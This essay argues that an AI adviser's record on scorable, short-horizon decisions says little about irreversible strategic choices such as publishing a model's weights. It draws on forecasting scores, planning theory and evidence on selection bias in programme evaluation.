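# Why decisions whose outcomes can be checked are unrepresentative of irreversible strategic choices

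## Checkable decisions and irreversible strategic choices

People usually judge an adviser by comparing what the adviser predicted or recommended with what happened, and they trust the adviser more after a run of successes. Companies now judge AI systems in much the same way. This method requires decisions whose results become known and can be compared with something, but many of the decisions on which people most want help don't provide such results. A government that enters a particular war, or a laboratory that publishes a dangerous method, does so only once and never learns what would have happened otherwise. An adviser's track record therefore covers a selected part of the decisions people might bring to it, and skill on that part may or may not extend to the rest.

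Suppose a company that builds AI models has spent two years consulting an AI adviser on questions such as whether a bill will pass by June, or whether a software patch will reduce the number of security incidents. The adviser has answered about 400 of these questions, and done it well. Now the board faces a different kind of question, which is whether to publish the weights of the company's newest model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run or retrain it on their own machines. A week after publication, there will be copies on thousands of disks, and the company will have no way to recall them.

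The 400 earlier questions are the adviser's scored decisions, and its results on them are its track record. The weights question is the target decision, where the board needs to know whether to trust the adviser. We assume the adviser is sincere: it reports what it believes, does not pick easy questions to improve its average, and has no hidden aims. The board is unsure only about how far the adviser's good judgment extends.

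### What it takes to check a decision

Few decisions are easier to check than whether to install the patch. Suppose the company has 2,000 servers. It installs the patch on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and waits thirty days. The unpatched servers have 40 incidents and the patched ones have 24. If the patch had no effect and incidents occurred independently, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The company now has decent evidence that the patch works and that the adviser was right to recommend it.

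The company could check this decision because three conditions were met. The result arrived within a month, soon enough to affect how much the company trusts the adviser next time. (The time between a decision and its known result is the horizon.) The engineers had agreed beforehand on what counts as an incident. And the unpatched servers gave a fair estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the company chosen the other option. A checkable decision is one that meets all three conditions. If the engineers had patched every server at once and incidents had fallen from 80 a month to 48, they would have had a prompt result and an agreed measure, but they could not have ruled out that the attackers had become less active for unrelated reasons.

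Repeated decisions can substitute for a control group. A company that has faced the same kind of choice fifty times, and chosen each of two options some of the time, can compare their results, provided that its choice did not vary with the circumstances.

The legislature votes on the bill only once, so there are no repeats and there is no control group. But nothing the company does changes the vote. Suppose that preparing for the new law costs $300,000 and that being caught unprepared would cost $1 million. After the vote, an accountant can calculate the cost of both the option the company chose and the one it rejected.

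Even so, one vote is a poor test of the advice. The adviser put the bill's chance of passing at 80%, which made the expected cost of going unprepared $800,000, compared with $300,000 for preparing. It recommended preparing, and the bill failed, so the company didn't need the preparations it had paid for. The recommendation was still good if 80% was the right figure, because bills with an 80% chance of passing fail one time in five. A single result reflects both the quality of the advice and luck, and it takes many results to separate the two.

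Luck averages out over many decisions, but no amount of data about what happened can supply a missing counterfactual. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) gives the hypothetical example of officials who blame street crime on a shortage of police and enlarge the force. Over the next few years arrests rise, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. The plan's defenders can say that crime would have risen faster without the extra officers, that an unusual influx of criminals spoiled the test, or that it is too early to tell. The outcome data cannot settle whether the plan worked, because nobody knows what the crime rate would have been in the same place and years with the old police force.

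Analysts can estimate a number like that, and often should. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) cites an estimate that imposing a strict quarantine in Britain one week earlier, in the first months of COVID-19, would have saved 23,000 lives. Nobody observed the earlier quarantine, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how the virus would have spread and how people would have behaved, and a critic who rejects the assumptions can reject the number. The company that patched half its servers has much stronger evidence, because it can compare them with the unpatched half.

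### Scoring forecasts

Much of an adviser's track record consists of forecasts, which are easier to score than decisions because scoring them doesn't require working out what would have happened under a different choice. Forecasts do need resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what will count as the forecast coming true. For a forecast that a bill will pass by June, the criteria would cover whether "pass" means one chamber or both, and whether the bill must be signed by the deadline.

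The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The adviser gave the bill an 80% chance of passing, and it failed. The adviser also gave a 70% chance that the patched servers would have fewer incidents, and they did.

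Bill: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Patch: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

Brier score: (0.64 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.365.

Somebody who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the adviser did worse than that on these two questions. But two questions are far too few to judge it by. If 80% is the right probability for bills of this kind, the adviser can expect an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on them, and over hundreds of questions its average score will settle close to its expected score. Squaring the errors also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

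Advice about a choice is harder to score, because it rests on at least two forecasts, one for each option. The company could score both forecasts about the patch because it ran both options side by side. It can't do that when deciding whether to publish the weights. Suppose the adviser sees a 10% chance of serious misuse within three years if the company publishes, and a 4% chance if it does not (thieves might steal the weights, or a rival might release something similar). The adviser recommends against publication, but the board publishes anyway, and three years pass without serious misuse. The 10% forecast gets a score of 0.01, but the 4% forecast can never be scored because it was about what would happen if the company kept the weights.

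A second adviser might reverse the numbers, giving 4% if the company publishes and 10% if it does not, reasoning that outside researchers find and fix flaws in published models. It would then give the opposite advice. Its one scorable forecast gets 0.0016, slightly better than the first adviser's 0.01. But both advisers thought three quiet years the most likely outcome, so the difference is almost no evidence of which adviser was right. Each recommendation depended on comparing two probabilities, and the board can test only the one for the option it chose.

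### Choices that change their own circumstances

The economist G. L. S. Shackle built a theory of decision around choices that no series of trials can inform. He started from ordinary experiments such as tossing a coin. Each toss resembles every other, so the results can be added up, and the share of heads in one long series is a guide to the next. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* explains that Shackle called such experiments "divisible" and "seriable", and contrasted them with the "crucial" decision, a single act that nobody can break down into smaller acts of the same type. In this account, pooling the crucial decisions of many people or firms does not help either, because they do not belong to one class.

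In Shackle's formula, a decision is crucial when "its very performance destroys forever the conditions in which it was undertaken". Crocco (2000) quotes this in *The Concept of Degrees of Uncertainty in Keynes, Shackle and Davidson*, with investment and the accumulation of wealth among the examples. Under an earlier, more careful version, quoted in Crocco (2002), a decision is crucial if the person choosing cannot rule out that the act will destroy those conditions. That wording is more useful to a board, which has to know what sort of decision it faces before it decides, when the destruction is still only a possibility.

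The destruction mostly happens through other people's responses. A state that develops one weapons system rather than another prompts its enemies to build their own, and it can never again choose between the two in its original situation. Derbyshire describes the same process in business, where a new product sets off responses and counter-responses from competitors that close some possibilities, open others and alter the rest. The company with the weights should also expect responses. Rivals may publish their own models, regulators may step in, and thousands of developers will build on what they have downloaded. If the company publishes a second model two years later, the first release will have helped shape the conditions for the second, so the two releases will not be repetitions of the same experiment.

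Derbyshire's main example is the oil company Shell, which cut its production capacity ahead of the oil crises of the 1970s. Shell could not test the cut first, because refining capacity is slow to remove and slow to restore. The decision turned out well, and rivals were left with capacity that no longer suited the market. Their results gave Shell a rough idea of what would have happened if it had kept its own capacity, though each rival had different contracts and refineries. A crucial decision may therefore leave some evidence about its alternative, but less evidence, and of lower quality, than a control group would provide.

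Shackle therefore concluded that probability is no use for crucial decisions, and this is where most economists disagreed with the theory. The standard reply, which goes back to Leonard Savage in the 1950s, is that a probability can be a degree of belief rather than a frequency, and a person can have a degree of belief about an event that will happen only once. On this view, the board can put the risk of misuse at 10% and act on it.

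Shackle's best answer concerns the outcomes that nobody has listed. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an adviser who spreads them over every outcome it can think of leaves none for the outcomes it has missed. It can add an item called "something else", but it is hard to say how probable that item should be. For a new model that strangers will retrain for their own purposes, "something else" could be most of the risk, and Derbyshire notes that analysts tend to make this item too small. This serious difficulty is a reason to distrust precise figures about the model's weights, but it does not show that no figure can be better than another.

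Crocco makes a related objection to Shackle, who held that only certainty counts as knowledge. In Crocco's counterexample, a visitor from another planet receives fifty years of pressure, temperature and rainfall readings along with today's measurements, but has no idea what they mean for tomorrow's weather. A professor of climatology with only some of today's measurements still knows a good deal about whether it will rain. Neither is certain, but the professor's judgment is better informed, and judgments about a crucial decision can differ in the same way. A narrower part of Shackle's argument survives and is still a problem for the board, because a one-off choice produces no series of results from which an outsider could find out whether an adviser is more like the professor or the visitor.

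Rittel and Webber reached a similar conclusion from their work on city planning. They divided problems into "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, and "wicked" ones, which in their view include nearly every question of public policy. A player who loses a chess game can set up the pieces again, and the loss seldom matters to anybody else, but planners cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it away. Rittel and Webber called every solution to a wicked problem a "one-shot operation", because it has lasting effects on people's lives and public finances. No test of a solution is final, since its consequences continue and later ones may outweigh all the benefits so far. The people affected also judge by different standards, so they may disagree about whether a solution succeeded even when they agree about what happened.

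Rittel and Webber also call wicked problems "essentially unique", meaning that however many similarities a new problem shares with an old one, there may always be another difference that matters more than all of them. For example, a city planning a subway may have a layout like San Francisco's, but copying San Francisco's solution could still be a mistake because its commuters have different habits. An adviser's good record on old problems therefore doesn't guarantee that they will notice the important difference in a new one.

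Researchers who study business strategy describe their subject in similar terms. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) lists high stakes, partly irreversible commitments, and late, noisy feedback among the features of strategy. Together, these literatures give a working definition of an irreversible strategic choice as one that somebody makes once, that is costly or impossible to undo, and that changes the situation in which later choices are made.

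### Irreversible does not mean uncheckable

That definition deliberately leaves out whether anyone can check the result. Rittel and Webber tend to combine irreversibility with uncheckability, since a wicked problem in their sense is impossible to undo or test, but ordinary decisions can have one trait without the other.

| | Checkable | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Patching half of a company's servers | Changing a school curriculum |
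| **Irreversible** | Removing a patient's appendix | Publishing a model's weights |

Removing an appendix is a clear example of an irreversible decision that people can check. A surgeon can't restore the appendix, and the patient will never find out how they would have fared with antibiotics. But appendicitis is common, so hospitals can randomly assign several hundred willing patients to surgery or antibiotics, count the complications over a year, and learn which treatment does better on average. In Shackle's terms, these irreversible but non-strategic operations are seriable, because removing one patient's appendix doesn't affect the next patient's.

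The curriculum is the opposite case, easier to reverse than to check. A school board that dislikes the new mathematics course can bring back the old textbooks next September. Finding out whether the course was better is much harder, since the benefits parents care about may take twenty years to appear, and parents disagree about what those benefits are. Rittel and Webber would object to calling this decision reversible at all, because the effects of an experimental curriculum follow pupils into adult life. The board can reverse the policy but not its effects on the children already taught. The same is true to a lesser extent of the patch, which engineers can remove without recovering the data lost in a bad month. The board could make the curriculum more checkable by trying it in half of its schools and comparing test scores, but it still would not know the effects on adult life for two decades.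 Both divisions in the table are matters of degree, and the curriculum is close to the line on each.

The decision to publish the weights is hard on both counts. Companies have published weights before, and those releases are useful as repeats up to a point. But the board is hesitating because the new model can do things the earlier ones could not, which is the kind of further difference Rittel and Webber warned about. A hundred harmless releases of weaker models provide little evidence about the first release of a stronger one.

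The two options also differ in how reversible they are. If the board withholds the weights today, it can still publish them next year, but it cannot undo publication. It therefore has a reason to wait if it may learn something in the meantime, even when the adviser leans slightly towards publication. Waiting also has an irreversible effect, because researchers who could have used the model this year permanently lose that year of use.

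### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Two AI companies faced a choice of this kind. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to such cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

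One part of this, whether an attack works, is highly checkable. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about an earlier set of attacks, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify because anybody can run the discoverer's code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results, which only speed up an attack, take more work to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the theorem as written is the one that matters. A handful of people could do either kind of check in secret. An adviser could build an excellent record on questions like these and on related ones, such as whether the companies will finish moving their systems on schedule.

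Whether to publish is a different question, and no result will settle it, because nobody will see what would have happened if the two companies had published in December 2026. Publication would have been final, since nobody can make cryptographers or criminals forget a method. Suppose the companies keep silent and no attack on the affected systems has come to light by the end of 2028. The silence may have protected everyone, or perhaps nobody else would have managed to use the findings. Full publication might have worked just as well by frightening slow organizations into switching sooner. It is also possible that an intelligence service found the weaknesses on its own and is secretly reading other people's messages. An attack in 2027 would be just as ambiguous, because the attacker could have found the weaknesses independently. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months,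 so a third discoverer is plausible, and the statement includes a warning that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

The closest comparison is Anthropic's publication in July 2026 of cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that the internet now runs on, so even if the July publication never leads to harm, that will be very weak evidence that publishing in December would have been safe.

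## Why checkable decisions are shorter, better understood and less disputed

An adviser's track record includes only decisions that somebody has scored, and these tend to have short horizons, familiar causes and agreed aims. Decisions with distant consequences are left out because scorers have to wait for the results. Many decisions whose causes are poorly understood are left out because scorers can't make a fair comparison, and many disputed ones are left out because people don't agree on how to measure success.

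Irreversible strategic choices tend to have the opposite features. Such a choice changes the circumstances of later ones, so its effects continue for years. Few past cases resemble it closely, and it usually affects many people who want different things. If that is right, most of the 400 questions on which the board has watched its adviser perform differ from the question about the weights in these important ways. Each step of this argument describes a tendency that has exceptions.

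### Results that arrive too late

Suppose a company consults an adviser on 720 decisions, spread evenly over 24 months. Results take one month to arrive for 240 of them, a year for another 240, and five years for the rest. At the end of the 24 months, the company scores every decision it can. A decision whose result takes *h* months to arrive can be scored by then only if the company made it in the first 24 − *h* months. The share of such decisions with results is therefore (24 − *h*) ÷ 24, or zero if *h* is more than 24.

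| Horizon | Decisions made | With results by month 24 | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 240 | 230 (96%) | 66% |
| 12 months | 240 | 120 (50%) | 34% |
| 60 months | 240 | 0 (0%) | 0% |

A third of the company's decisions had five-year horizons, and none of them is in the record. One-month decisions were also a third of the total, but they make up two thirds of the record. The company scored every decision it could, without picking easy cases or hiding bad results, so the skew came entirely from how long the outcomes took to arrive.

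A longer record is less skewed. If the company kept the same adviser and the same mix of decisions for ten years, half of the five-year decisions would have results, and those results would make up 21% of the record. But companies rarely keep an AI model for ten years. A company that switched models every twelve months, and began a new record each time, would be able to score eleven twelfths of its one-month decisions and no others. It could apply the old model's record to the new one, but it would then be assuming that the two models are equally good at five-year decisions, which is the sort of thing it wanted to learn from the record.

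Real collections of forecasts have the same gap. The data in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) lack most long-term forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, because nobody can verify the events yet. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested an AI forecaster on questions from ForecastBench, a public test with eight standard resolution dates, but could score only the dates at 7, 30 and 90 days. Some questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, will stay open until 2100.

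A few long-range forecasts do resolve early, but only when the event in question happens. Suppose the adviser sees a 10% chance that thieves will steal the weights within five years. If they succeed next spring, the forecast resolves as a yes, but it cannot resolve as a no until all five years have passed. If a company scores its resolved forecasts after two years, the only five-year forecasts of this kind it can include are those where the event happened. An adviser who rightly thought those events unlikely will seem to have underestimated them.

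*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated this with an imaginary forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. Even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus, only 35 of which had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. Tests of AI systems have the same flaw. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set had resolved early. Its example of a question that could cause this problem is whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036.

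Leaving out every forecast whose deadline has not passed removes the bias, but it also removes the long-range forecasts. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 near Ridgecrest at less than 10%. Eleven years later, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck there. Lehmann points out that the forecasts as a whole cannot be scored fairly until 2038, even though this one looks like a miss.

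Lehmann would rather have forecasters give a probability for each year, so that analysts can score the years that have passed. The company could ask its adviser for the chance of theft in each of the next five years and score the first two. That would be a real improvement, but the company still wouldn't know how well the adviser foresees dangers that take four years to develop.

In the 1980s, astronomers published the path of the Moon's shadow across Spain in August 2026. People trusted the forecast long before the eclipse because the same equations had already given many correct predictions at shorter horizons, and human actions don't affect the Moon's path. An adviser that had existed for only two years would have no five-year eclipse forecasts in its record, but its one-year forecasts would test the same calculation. After a release of the model's weights, the first year is a much poorer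 guide to the fifth, because other people will have responded to the release by then.

### Causes that nobody understands well

Without a control group, the company can estimate a counterfactual from repeated cases, from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) or from a causal model it has reason to trust. An adviser needs the same information to choose well. Fifty earlier patches make the next one easier to predict and to evaluate. The first release of a model with new abilities has few similar cases before it, so the adviser has less to reason from and the board has less to check the adviser's reasoning against.

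The difference also grows over time, because the adviser and the engineers can learn from each scored patch, while people learn much less about the next strategic choice from one that nobody can score.

Even deciding what to measure takes some understanding of the problem. Rittel and Webber use the example of poverty, which might come from a weak economy, a lack of skills, poor health or other causes. They argue that officials who settle on a cause have, in effect, already chosen a solution. An official who blames a lack of skills would count qualifications, and one who blames poor health would count illnesses. Either could report success while people stayed poor.

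Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser, compares the questions that researchers score with the questions that a grantmaking foundation faces. The researchers' questions came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long study of political experts was published in 2005. Tetlock asked, for example, whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. He worded each question precisely enough that nobody could reasonably dispute the answer, gave options that covered every outcome without overlapping, and chose subjects for which forecasters could look up base rates.

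The foundation's staff, by contrast, made their forecasts quickly while filling in a form about a proposed grant. Few of the forecasts had a clear base rate, and some concerned events that had never happened. Most were also vague, because the factors that mattered most to the grant were "~impossible or prohibitively costly to state precisely". Answers to precise questions about other things would have been less useful in deciding whether to make the grant.

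Muehlhauser thought these differences were a reason to expect the foundation's forecasts to be less accurate than those of Tetlock's experts, other things being equal. But some grants relied on stable long-run trends, which he thought might be easier to predict than some of what Tetlock asked about. The comparison is one insider's description of one foundation, without a count of how many forecasts had each flaw. It is good evidence that carefully chosen questions can leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know, but weaker evidence about how often they do.

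Predictions get vaguer as the horizon lengthens. Anyone can check the 1972 prediction that the atmosphere would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. It was wrong, because the figure was about 370. But a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 included no standard of reliability. Another prediction was that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating by 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the growth of the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A forecaster in 1964 could hardly have done better, since the things that needed defining did not exist yet.

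Some checkable decisions are still poorly understood, because people can check a decision they do not understand if they can repeat it often enough. In *Should the Randomistas Continue to Rule?*, Ravallion (2019) describes a trial in which researchers gave vouchers at random to people on a public work scheme. Any firm that hired a voucher holder could claim a wage subsidy, which was meant to encourage hiring. The vouchers raised employment, but administrative records showed that firms had claimed very few subsidies. Interviews suggested that job seekers had used the vouchers as letters of introduction.

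An adviser who recommended those vouchers because firms respond to cheap labour would have scored well despite a bad theory. The score would be fair, since the advice worked, but it would be a poor guide to whether the adviser could judge a proposal to double the subsidy, where the theory matters. Randomized trials therefore weaken the link between checking and understanding, but they rely on many similar cases, and the board has only one model to publish.

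### Results that do not end the argument

People can disagree on what counts as success because they dispute the facts and expect different results, or because they have different aims and would judge the same results differently.

If two analysts give a bill an 80% and a 40% chance of passing by June, their dispute is about facts and will be over by July. A dispute about aims can continue even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the board publishes the model's weights, and three years later every director accepts the same audit of what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Criminals used the model to commit $40 million of fraud that would have been impossible without it, and 300 rural hospitals used it to read scans when they could not have afforded any other way to have them read. One director calls the release a success. Another calls it a failure because the fraud victims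 never agreed to bear losses for the hospitals' benefit. More data would not settle their disagreement, and they would also disagree about whether the adviser who recommended publication gave good advice.

Real boards rarely have such a complete audit, so they usually have both disputes at once. Directors can question the fraud figures if they dislike the release, or the hospitals' alternatives if they like it. Rittel and Webber observe that in public policy nobody has the power to set formal rules for deciding who is right.

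Sometimes people can solve the problem of vague wording by appointing a judge. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question on whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing" evidence by the end of 2018 for a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction. The question named two people who would decide what was convincing, and three physicists who would vote if those two disagreed. Forecasters could then predict the verdict, but good judges are expensive, and forecasters have to predict the judges' psychology as well as the physics. Appointing judges works less well for disputed aims, because directors who disagree about whether fraud victims should bear the cost of hospital scans will also disagree about who should sit on the panel.

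Election forecasts are easy to score even though elections divide people bitterly, which seems to contradict the pattern that checkable questions are less disputed. Voters disagree about who should win, but the forecasts only predict who will. Electoral law fixes the date and the counting method in advance, and supporters of both candidates usually accept the count. A society can therefore create a way to settle a question even when its members want opposite outcomes, and a good deal of law and accounting exists for that purpose.

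A vote count shows who won an election, but not whether the voters chose well. Nor can it show whether a losing party picked the wrong candidate, because the alternative candidate never ran. Disputed aims are therefore a bigger obstacle to scoring recommendations than to scoring forecasts. Even checkable questions can be hard to answer in advance. Muehlhauser suspects that nobody can beat chance at predicting which party will hold a majority two elections from now, though the answer will eventually be clear.

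### The trade-off between rigor and relevance

A board that wants evidence about its adviser could respond by looking for questions that are both checkable and close to the target decision. For the weights, it might consider these:

- Will at least 100,000 accounts download the weights in the first month?
- Within three years, will prosecutors in any large economy charge somebody with a fraud of over $10 million that used the model?
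- Will the world be safer in 2040 if the company publishes than if it does not?

Anybody can score the question about downloads, but the answer hardly matters to the choice. The question about prosecutions is closer to what worries the board, but its answer takes three years and leaves out every crime that the police fail to trace. The board wants to know the answer to the question about 2040, which nobody will ever be able to score.

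Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. For threats to humanity's survival, the most useful questions may take decades to resolve, and those that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance. Claims about what a policy would have achieved "can never be objectively resolved". They recommend asking a mixture of questions, so that the strengths of some offset the weaknesses of others. For questions that will never resolve, they suggest asking skilled forecasters to predict one another's answers.

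They also propose a way to find better short-term questions. Experts work backwards from the distant outcome to events that would change their minds about it and that will resolve within a few years. In a trial of this method, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight highly accurate forecasters then estimated how far each answer would move their own probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers did the same for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

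People who care about a distant outcome can therefore do much better than to score the popular questions, although those questions were worth very little to begin with. The researchers rated each question as a percentage of the most that any question could be worth to the forecasters. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and the best new question that will resolve by 2030, about AI systems taking away large numbers of people's rights or assets, scored 3.55%. The exact figures are weakly supported, because they rely on eight people's estimates of how their own minds would change. But they would have to be far too low for a short-term question to stand in for the long-term one.

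In a second project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 looking for questions that would bring their views closer together. By the end, the typical worried participant saw a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the typical sceptic saw a 0.12% chance. The participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close about 5% of that gap.

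This was mostly a dispute about facts, since hardly anybody favours a catastrophe, but it depended on questions that short-term results barely help to answer. Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Several good short-term questions might reduce the disagreement more than one would, and participants may change their minds more in 2030 than they expected to. But a forecaster could answer most of the short-term questions well and still be badly wrong about the rest of the century.

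### Which decisions people choose to score

The skew described so far comes from the decisions themselves. People add to it when they choose, for good reasons, where to start measuring. The best evidence comes from Opower, a company that mailed American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. Electricity companies tested the reports in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Each trial was a fair test of the reports in its own area.

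Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested how well the first ten trials predicted the results of the other 101. In the first ten, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott had detailed data on the 508,000 households in those trials and used two standard methods to adjust for differences between them and the later households. The predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points above the true average of 1.26%, or a third to a half too high. Nationwide, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

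The early sites were favourable in several ways. Electricity companies began with the customers who used the most power and so could save the most. Residents of the areas that adopted the programme sooner were richer and more environmentally minded, and they responded more to it. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until others had shown that the reports worked, and their customers saved less. The adjustments could not capture all of this. For instance, electrically heated homes had saved more in the early trials, and more of the later homes had electric heating, so one method raised the predicted savings for the later sites, where savings turned out to be lower.

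Starting with the customers most likely to benefit is sensible if a company can reach only some of them or is unsure whether a programme works. A company with a new AI adviser will probably also try it first where it has plentiful data and willing staff. If the adviser does best on those problems, its early record will overstate how well it would do on others. The bias can also make a new programme look worse than it would elsewhere because, as Allcott notes, organizations keen on testing may already have good programmes, which would leave a new one with less to improve.

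In a more serious case, from medicine, two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. Allcott cites later research showing that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

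These gaps appeared between different uses of the same report and the same operation. Releasing a software patch and publishing a model's weights differ much more, so the Opower figures can't be used to estimate the error in generalizing from one to the other. They do show that many careful tests can add up to a misleading sample. Allcott still thought such tests had value, because extrapolating from trials elsewhere gave better estimates for the Opower sites than studying the same site without a control group.

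Ravallion makes a similar complaint about the economics of poverty. Randomized trials suit fairly simple programmes that have clear participants, produce results soon and have little effect on non-participants. They made up more than 80% of the World Bank's new impact evaluations in 2007–10, up from 19% before 2005. Ravallion worries that economists are learning more about the policies that fit the method and less about the rest, such as reforms to a whole health system. Long-term evaluations are also rare because managers would have to pay for lessons that arrive only in time to help somebody else's project.

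Forecasting questions reflect the preferences of the people who write them. Paleka and colleagues report that users of Polymarket, a betting site, favour sports and cryptocurrency prices. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they examined came from one database of armed conflicts, from which a few templates can generate thousands of questions. An adviser tested on these questions would have dealt with many serious subjects, but mostly by predicting whether a number would rise or fall.

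Part of the skew is a matter of choice, so people can reduce it. In 2019 a review found suitable plans for measuring the effects of only 8% of spending on major British government projects. In 2025 Britain's Evaluation Task Force reviewed 227 such projects, including railways, hospitals and defence programmes, with a total cost of £834 billion. According to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*, 34% of them had good evaluation plans.

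Projects without robust plans still accounted for £456 billion, or 55% of the cost, according to Civil Service World's *Departments getting better at evaluating major projects*. Some had left the design of an evaluation too late or could not get the data, and some senior officials regarded evaluation as a "luxury". A determined government could correct these ordinary failings. The figures also imply that the projects with good plans were larger, averaging about £5 billion each against £3 billion for the others, so importance alone does not make a decision impossible to check.

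### How strong the tendency is

The strongest of the three premises is that checkable decisions are shorter, which is nearly a matter of arithmetic. A two-year record cannot contain the full result of a five-year decision, and the only ways around this are to split the decision into shorter parts or to rely on a process as regular as the Moon's orbit. The premise that checkable decisions are better understood is weaker, because a randomized trial can show whether a decision worked even when nobody knows why. The premise that they are less disputed is weaker still. It holds only for disputes about what would count as success, since opponents who want different results can still accept the same measurement of what happened.

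Loose tendencies can combine to produce a large skew. Suppose a company scores 80% of its decisions with short horizons, familiar causes and agreed aims, and that a long horizon, unfamiliar causes and disputed aims each halve that share. It will then score only 10% of the decisions with all three of these features. If it faces equal numbers of both kinds, its record will contain eight of the first kind for every one of the second. The true ratio could be smaller because the features overlap in practice. It will be far larger for decisions whose results come after the record ends.

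Irreversible strategic choices also vary in how closely they resemble checkable decisions. Shell could not easily reverse its cut in refining capacity, but its managers broadly agreed that they wanted the company to make money, and they knew the result within a few years. A good record on ordinary business decisions would have been some guide to that choice. The board deciding whether to publish its model's weights will wait longer for the result, the danger is less familiar, and its directors want different things.

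## What an unrepresentative record can and cannot show

An unrepresentative sample can still give a good estimate. Pollsters who reach too many pensioners and too few students can give each pensioner's answer less weight and each student's more, and the result is often accurate for the whole country. This works only if they reached some students. A company can correct its adviser's record in the same way, but only if the record includes some decisions of every kind the company wants advice on.

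### Correcting the mix

A hypothetical company's adviser has a record of 1,000 scored recommendations. Of these, 800 were about routine decisions, such as whether to install a patch, and 90% were right. The other 200 were about moderately novel decisions, such as whether to start selling in a country where the company had no customers, and 70% were right. The adviser was right 860 times in total (720 + 140), so the company can truthfully report an accuracy of 86%.

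Next year's decisions will have a different mix. The company expects 20% of them to be routine and 80% to be moderately novel, and the figure of 86% gives too much weight to patches. Reweighting replaces the mix in the record with the mix among the target decisions:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

With any number of kinds, the formula is

accuracy on target decisions = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

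where each *w* is the share of target decisions that belong to one kind, and each *a* is the adviser's accuracy on the scored decisions of that kind. The company can get the same answer by weighting individual decisions. Routine ones make up 80% of the record but 20% of the target, so each counts as a quarter of a decision. Each moderately novel one counts as four.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 1,000 decisions, the 95% margin of error on the original 86% is about two percentage points either way. The margin on the corrected 74% is about five points, because most of that estimate depends on 200 decisions.

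It also relies on two assumptions that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) identifies behind the standard corrections for skewed samples. The first is that, within each kind of case, the scored cases resemble the unscored ones, so that the adviser's accuracy is the same for both. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of entering the sample.

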